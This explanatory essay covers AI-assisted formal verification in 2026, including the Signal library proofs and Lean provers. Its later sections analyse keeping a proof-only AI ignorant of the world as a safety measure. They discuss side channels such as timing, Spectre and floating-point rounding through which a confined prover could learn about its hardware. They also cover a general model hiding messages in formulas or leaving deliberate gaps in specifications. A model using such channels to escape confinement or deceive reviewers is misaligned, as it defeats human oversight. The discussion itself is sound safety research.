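Google DeepMind's project of November 2026 had far more to specify. Signal is a messaging service that encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipient can read them. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of libsignal, the library that does the encryption, in the form in which an Arm processor runs it. The properties include:

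- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the secret that two phones agree on when they start a conversation.
- Authentication: nobody can pass off a message as coming from someone else.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals a phone's current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, later messages can become private again.

Each of these needs a precise account of what an attacker can do, such as recording traffic, changing messages or stealing keys at a certain moment. That account depends partly on facts that can't be learned from the library's instructions, such as the fact that people lose their phones.

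An AI agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the agents ran on Gemini Carbon, one of Google's general models, and that human experts decided what they should prove.

The paper counts about 6.5 million lines of proof. The summary of DeepMind's announcement, by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million", which is less exact but doesn't strictly conflict. Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*, also uses the 6.5 million figure and puts the verified code at 560 KB. An instruction on this kind of processor takes 4 bytes, so the code has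 at most about 140,000 instructions, with at least 46 lines of proof for each on average, compared with about 33 in the example from the Theorem project.

The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that a reader has to trust, or 0.4 percent of the text. These lines contain the specifications and the definition of the processor's instructions. In seL4, people wrote both the specification and the proofs, so the specification's share of the text was a rough guide to its share of the effort. Here the share doesn't indicate effort, because agents produced the other 99.6 percent. The 26,000 lines would fill about 450 pages if printed like the seL4 proofs, and the people who approve them have to understand both cryptography and Arm processors.

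EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks and that the agents flagged roughly 1 percent of the codebase for closer human review. If that means the Lean text, people had about 65,000 lines to review. The four weeks probably don't include building AlphaProof Code. Even so, seL4's proofs took years and didn't involve cryptography.

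The team also tested the setup by putting two previously fixed bugs back into copies of the program. For each copy, the system proved that the program violates one of the security theorems. This is some evidence that the specification isn't too weak, but two bugs are a small sample, and both were of a known kind.

DeepMind used two kinds of proof, which make different assumptions about the encryption. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption cannot be broken without the key. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any practical algorithm, and shows that breaking the protocol would require breaking one of the mathematical building blocks underneath it. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, and a symbolic proof of handshake secrecy covers an attacker with a future quantum computer. In both cases, the security of the building blocks is part of E.

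The team also limited the proof by choosing to verify only a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. According to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026), the parts the proof leaves out include group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and leaks through side channels such as timing. Key generation matters a great deal because if a faulty phone gave every user the same key, the theorems would still be true, but anybody could read the messages.

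### Provers trained for Lean and general agents

A proof-only AI could not have chosen Signal's security properties or worked out how programmers call an XML library, but it might have been able to write the proofs. Once the specification was fixed, the provers in both projects had to prove a formal statement and have a kernel check the proof, as a proof-only AI would. These provers were general models, though, so the projects don't show whether knowledge from outside mathematics helped them.

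Early experience favored the general models. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a verification expert tried to formalize an old paper about programs that run several tasks at once. He started with a few models trained to write Lean proofs, but none really helped because they could only prove single theorems. Most of his time went into choosing concepts, expressing them in Lean, splitting theorems into lemmas and working out why something had failed. Claude Code, a general coding agent, could work on all of these.

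It was not yet worthwhile in 2025. He got through about half of his plan and thought he would probably have been faster by hand. In the worst failures, Claude misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments and later relied on them. He also stresses that he did not test the specialized models systematically.

Goedel-Code-Prover, a small, specialized model with 8 billion parameters, proved 62 percent of 427 programming tasks, starting from a fixed program and specification for each. The next best system in the comparison, a prover trained for mathematics, proved about 24 percent. General models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than that, but they had to write each proof in a single pass, while Goedel-Code-Prover could split the problem into lemmas and revise its proofs when Lean reported an error. Li and colleagues note that the systems didn't get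 equal amounts of computing.

A general model can outperform Goedel-Code-Prover when it gets similar help. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 tools for working in Lean but no additional training. The main agent can delegate lemmas to other agents, which can delegate parts of them in turn. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. On VERINA, a set of 189 introductory tasks also included in the other comparison, this system proved or refuted every statement, while Goedel-Code-Prover had proved 130.

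This is still not a fair test of whether general knowledge helps. Fable 5 is newer and presumably far larger, it may have used much more computing, and its score includes refutations. The two studies do suggest that the tools around a model can matter as much as its training. Splitting a goal, trying several approaches at once and reading error messages all help a prover, and none requires facts about hospitals or phones.

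The specialized prover isn't a proof-only AI either. Li and colleagues started from Qwen, a general language model, and trained it on more than 400,000 examples written with the help of GPT-5.2 and Gemini. Part of its skill comes from models trained on a great deal of text about the world. A clean experiment would train two provers of the same size, one on formal mathematics and programs only and the other on ordinary text as well, and give them the same tools. No such experiment seems to have been published.

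Li and colleagues give one reason the narrow prover might not be far behind. Textbooks and online discussions are full of mathematical arguments, and reading them helps a model write mathematical proofs. Hardly anyone has written in ordinary language about how to prove that a particular program meets its specification. If so, wide reading should help less with programs than with theorems. It could still help indirectly, because a model that recognizes a stretch of instructions as a known encryption routine can guess what they compute, while a proof-only AI would have to work it out.

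Some proof work still remains for both people and machines. Fable 5 had solved nearly all the problems in existing tests, so Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test from 2,045 Rust programs. One agent read each program and an English description of its problem, then wrote formal statements about the program. A second agent had to prove or refute each statement without changing it. With a limit of 30 minutes per statement, the second agent proved 1,054 of 2,000, or 52.7 percent. Some of the rest may have been false, because the first agent was also told to write false statements.

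These programs are harder because they use machine integers. Every addition might overflow, and the prover has to show that it doesn't, even when overflow has nothing to do with the mathematical idea behind the program. This work is tedious, but a machine can do it with only the program and the rules of arithmetic. The test required general knowledge only for reading the English problem and saying what a correct answer would be.

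### Kleppmann's forecast a year later

In December 2025, Kleppmann predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He expected proofs to take little effort and specification to become the hard part. He also thought the remaining obstacle would be more cultural than technical, because engineers would have to realize that the method had become practical.

His prediction about the proofs came true sooner than most people would have guessed. In 2025, letting Claude help with one paper could slow an expert down, but by the end of 2026 agents had written millions of lines of proof about software that people use every day.

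The evidence on specification is more mixed. Tolmach and Klaus agree that the bottleneck has moved to specification. They give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at the same time. Before anyone can prove anything about it, somebody has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory errors, the order in which items come out, or whether one part can block another, and also whether a request for memory can fail. The Signal project supports their view, since its people worked mainly on what to prove and which parts to trust. But the no-crash theorems for 123 libraries needed hardly any new specification, because one simple rule and a set of old tests were enough. Specification seems to become the bottleneck when people want a program to do something in particular.

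Tolmach and Klaus probably overstate the history when they write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. That work comes to a little over two person-years, and only if one counts the prototype.

Whether verification has become mainstream depends on what counts. Keles, who made a similar forecast in the same month, now considers it fulfilled. He points to many new companies and to the developers of leading coding tools, who have begun to discuss verification publicly. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, noticed a large rise in searches for the subject and many engineers learning Lean. He thinks AI coding is the main cause, partly because people no longer understand the programs that agents write and need another way to check those programs.

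These are signs of interest more than of use. In June, Hansen (2026) wrote in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language* that verification tools had made no noticeable impact on the broader culture of software engineering. In his view, it doesn't matter how well language models write proofs if working engineers never ask for them, and engineers won't ask unless they know that provably correct code is possible. The large projects since then weaken his case a little, but specialists at AI companies and verification firms ran them. Ordinary teams may work more like Cherny, who has an agent formalize some code and find bugs, and ends up with better software but no theorem about it.

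## What a specification tells a restricted prover about the world

A proof-only AI starts with no knowledge of the world, but it gains some from every specification of something outside mathematics. The agents that verified the Signal program worked from descriptions of an Arm processor and of attackers who steal keys. From the same files, a prover that knew nothing else about the world could infer that some people have secrets and others want them. This matters because some AI safety researchers hope that an AI confined to mathematics would be safer because it knows nothing about the world.

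### A processor and an elevator

Suppose the AI receives part of a processor description, which contains these rules:

- There are 32 registers of 32 bits each, and *zero* always holds 0.
- Storing a byte at address 268,435,456 sends it to *serial_port*.
- A program in *user_mode* can use only the memory that *supervisor_mode* has assigned to it.
- Every 10 milliseconds, *timer* interrupts the program and switches to *supervisor_mode*.

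A capable reader could infer from this that the builders count in binary and like powers of two, since the address is 2²⁸. Bytes sent to the serial port never come back, so something outside the machine probably receives them. The two modes suggest that several programs share the machine and that the builders don't trust all of them. The timer suggests that other work is waiting.

Suppose the AI has to verify an elevator controller. The left column below gives the physical model and the required behavior, where a prime means "rate of change". The right column gives the same content after an engineer replaced the names and changed the units.

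| With names and units | With random names and new units |
|---|---|
| height′ = speed | d′ = a |
| speed′ = pull/mass − 9.81 | a′ = b/c − 1 |
| The mass is between 800 and 1,400 kilograms | 1 ≤ c ≤ 1.75 |
| The acceleration is at most 1 meter per second squared, up or down | −0.102 ≤ a′ ≤ 0.102 |
| The doors open only when the car is at rest at a floor, and the floors are 3 meters apart, from 0 to 27 meters | e only if a = 0 and d is one of 0, 1, …, 9 |
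| Once open, the doors stay open for at least 4 seconds | Once e is true, it stays true for at least 7.23 time units |

The left column contains a constant of nature, 9.81, and the fact that gravity slows a rising car by the same amount whatever its mass. A reader who already knows about animals and buildings could also guess from it that the passengers weigh up to 600 kilograms in total, fit between floors 3 meters apart, dislike sudden movements and need a few seconds to get through a door. To make the same guesses, a proof-only AI would first have to come up with the idea of a passenger.

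### What renaming removes

The right column is enough for a proof. A prover needs the equations, the numbers and a way to tell the symbols apart, but not the fact that *e* stands for open doors. It doesn't need comments either, since the kernel ignores them.

The names in a specification can convey a lot about the world. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in TLA+ specifications with random ones and kept the 111 specifications whose renamed copies still passed the model checker. A third of the 1,788 replaced names were words from the system's field. For example, a specification of a microwave oven uses the names *door*, *radiation* and *DoorSafety*. Someone who had never seen a microwave could learn from those names that radiation is dangerous and that a door keeps it in. If the names were random, they would see only a rule about two variables.

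Provers can work without meaningful names. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, gave five language models 68 Lean problems about the natural numbers, with the usual names and with increasingly scrambled ones. With scrambled names, the three models trained to reason at length, including GPT-5, kept roughly the same accuracy. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved fewer problems, and all five took longer. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2020), in *ENIGMA Anonymous*, guided an older kind of theorem prover without using symbol names at all, and it performed about as well as with guidance that uses them. One simple version replaces each symbol with its number of inputs, so *plus* becomes *f2*, as does every other function with two inputs. The survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (2024) reports that this "performed surprisingly well in practice".

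A name can also be wrong, and no kernel will detect the error. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) cites a finding that misleading names harm language models' analysis of code more than random ones do. If someone misnames the elevator's *e* "doors_closed", the proof stays valid, but a prover that learns from names will learn something false.

### What the structure still gives away

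Changing the units turned 9.81 into 1, but 0.102 and 7.23 are ratios, so they are the same in any units. The acceleration limit, for example, is always about a tenth of gravity. An engineer could hide the exact figures by specifying a slightly stricter property, with values such as 0.1 and 8, because a proof of the stricter property also proves the original one, but the specification would still include ten evenly spaced stopping places.

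How much a prover can infer from a specification depends on what it has seen before. Li's renamed problems kept the structure of ordinary arithmetic, and Li warns that a model could recognize that structure and translate the problems back, although no model's output mentioned doing so. Similarly, a general model might recognize RISC-V from its 32 registers, one of which is always 0. A proof-only AI could compare such features only with other specifications it had received.

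Structure reveals much more when combined with observations. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) describes an attack on a circuit with 200 disguised gates, each of which could be any of three types, allowing 3²⁰⁰ possible circuits, a number with 96 digits. A solver needed less than an hour and just tens of input-output examples to identify what the circuit computes. But the attackers had a working chip to query, and knowing what a circuit computes doesn't reveal why anybody wanted it.

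The prover could also get information from its own computer. Computers round fractions, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). In a forum discussion of *side channels input versus output*, one commenter points out that if eight processor cores each add up an eighth of a list, the rounding errors can reveal that arrangement. Each such detail gives the prover a few bits of information about the kind of machine it runs on.

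### Hiding the question from the prover

For some problems, people can get an answer from a helper without revealing the question. Suppose someone wants to know which power of 2 leaves remainder 9 when divided by 11, but doesn't want to mention the 9. They secretly pick a random number, say 3, and multiply 9 by 2³. The result, 72, leaves remainder 6, so they ask about 6 instead. The helper answers 9, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves remainder 6. Subtracting the secret 3 gives the answer to the original question, 6, since 2⁶ = 64 leaves remainder 9. The helper saw only a random-looking 6, which could have come from any starting number from 1 to 10.

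This trick probably can't work for proofs in general. Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian studied the problem in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. Their main result, as summarized in *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990), is that someone with ordinary computing power cannot get the answer to an NP-hard problem from a single powerful helper while hiding everything but the question's length, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and searching for a proof of limited length is one of them. In *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, Mu and Vasudevan extended the limit to methods that leak a negligible amount of information.

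These results assume a helper with unlimited computing power, so they don't rule out ordinary encryption, which only has to resist a helper with limited computing power. They also don't show that the leaked information is useful. A prover that learns the right column of the elevator table has learned more than its length, but the extra information may be harmless.

### Using a law without a reason to believe it

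The prover can use the equation for the elevator's speed without any evidence that things fall. If someone replaced 9.81 with 3.71, the figure for Mars, a proof would be just as valid, as with the two kinds of chip arithmetic. The equation is an assumption, and a proof that uses it gives the prover no evidence about where the elevator is.

Still, the fact that somebody wrote 9.81 is some evidence about the world. A prover that received specifications for a crane, a drone and an elevator, all with the same constant, might conclude that they came from the same place. To conclude that objects there really fall at that rate, it would also have to assume that the writers were describing their own surroundings and had measured them correctly. They could have invented the value, as video game writers do. An engineer can weaken this evidence by using different units for each task, so that the same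 number never appears twice.

The difference between assuming and believing protects people less than one might hope, because an AI with plans of its own could act on a guess and might lose little if the guess were wrong.

### Whether ignorance makes a prover safer

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give reasons for keeping an AI ignorant of people. If an AI designing a city's transit system has learned what people approve of, its design may look good because it suits the people checking it, whereas a design that looks good is more likely to be good if the AI knows only about transit. They compare this to an exam, which is a better test of students who studied the subject than of students who studied past exams. They also argue that an AI without a model of people would find it much harder to manipulate them, hide its activities or guess which loopholes they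 had overlooked.

The argument about checking matters little for a bare proof, because how a proof looks doesn't affect whether a kernel accepts it. The argument matters more when the AI also writes the program. A specification usually allows many programs, and an AI that understood people could pick one that does harm in a way the specification's writers had missed, while a proof-only AI would find such a program only by accident.

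Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that even abstract puzzles leak a little about the people who set them, and that somebody has to turn useful tasks into specifications that don't depend on a model of people. How much leaks depends on the task:

- Fermat's Last Theorem reveals almost nothing except an interest in whole numbers.
- A no-crash theorem comes with a model of a processor and an operating system.
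- Signal's security properties describe parties who communicate, and attackers who intercept and steal.
- Ammann's proposed check for viruses would give the prover a model of how viral proteins get into human cells, which is knowledge that people might particularly want to keep from a powerful AI.

A specification about minds gives a prover a different kind of information. To prove that an AI design is safe, the prover may have to reason about systems that choose actions for their consequences. Kumar and Garrabrant note that predicting such a system can turn into a search among systems of the same kind, which might produce a part of the predicting AI with goals of its own. They consider the added risk small. Withholding facts about people would not remove it, because such a specification could contain none.

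A prover that knows few facts about the world may still be able to reason well about it. In the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that an AI trained only to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without acquiring goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with the same reasoning they use to make hand axes and deal with each other, so an AI good at one might be good at the rest. He compared building an AI that can only prove theorems to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If he is right, a very capable prover could do a lot with a few facts. But he expected any workable approach to AI safety to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it doesn't need, which is a reason to tell the prover as little as possible.

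### The case that limited disclosure is enough

Dalrymple defends a more optimistic view in *side channels input versus output*. An attacker outside a computer can measure its heat or listen to its fans, but a program that computes a fixed mathematical function has no such access to the world. Its result depends only on its inputs, so it can learn only what they reveal, provided the computer runs it without clocks, network access or other sources of unpredictable results.

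Dalrymple considers an input safe if it would be just as likely in a universe where atoms worked differently and octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds had built the AI. Games of Go that an AI plays against itself would pass this test, and so would most pure theorems. The elevator specification would fail, at least with its original names and units. But an input that fails doesn't reveal everything about the world. The elevator specification contains no virology, and no amount of reasoning about floors and doors will produce the sequence of a virus. *I’ve updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further and assigns zero probability to an AI learning virology from data that contains none.

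Commenters on Dalrymple's post doubted that real computers are so well sealed. Programs have exploited faults in processors and memory to get information they shouldn't have, as in the Spectre attack, and cosmic rays can flip bits. Dalrymple answered that Spectre needs some way to measure time, and that memory errors are too rare to matter. At 0.2 to 20 errors per billion hours of use, the 1 to 3 million device-hours that went into training GPT-3 would produce at most 0.06 errors on average. Larger training runs would have more, but a randomly flipped bit contains no useful facts about life on Earth. The timing objection is harder to dismiss, since an unknown fault might let a program build its own clock.

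Telling a prover only what its task requires therefore seems likely to withhold most of what matters when the task involves an elevator, but much less when it involves a vaccine. People have argued about this far more than they have measured it. The renaming experiments tested whether models can still prove things without familiar names, but those models had already been trained on text about the world. Nobody seems to have trained a prover on formal material alone, given it a series of specifications and then tested what it had inferred about the people who wrote them.

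### Dividing the work between a specifier and a prover

One arrangement would use a system with broad knowledge and keep the prover ignorant:

1. People or a general model write the specification, with clear names, units and comments, and people review it.
2. A simple program removes the comments, replaces the names, changes the units and keeps a key.
3. The restricted prover returns a proof or a counterexample.
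4. The program uses the key to restore the names and units, and a kernel checks any proof against the specification that people reviewed.

A mistake in the renaming program would not get an invalid proof accepted, because the final check would fail, but it could reveal information about the world to the prover. The program also stops a general model from passing advice to the prover in comments or names, although the model could still hide a message in the formulas.

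Nobody has to trust the prover to be honest about its proofs, so most of the trust rests on whoever writes and reviews the specification. If a general model writes it, the arrangement still depends on a system that knows a lot about people and could leave a gap on purpose, as Ammann fears. The specification is at least much shorter than the proofs, as in the Signal project, so reviewers can concentrate on the part where knowledge of the world could do the most damage. CLEVER's faulty specifications suggest that reviewers may still miss flaws.

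Li's results suggest that the arrangement also slows provers down, because it deprives them of familiar names. The large projects of 2026 avoided this slowdown by using general models for the proofs as well.
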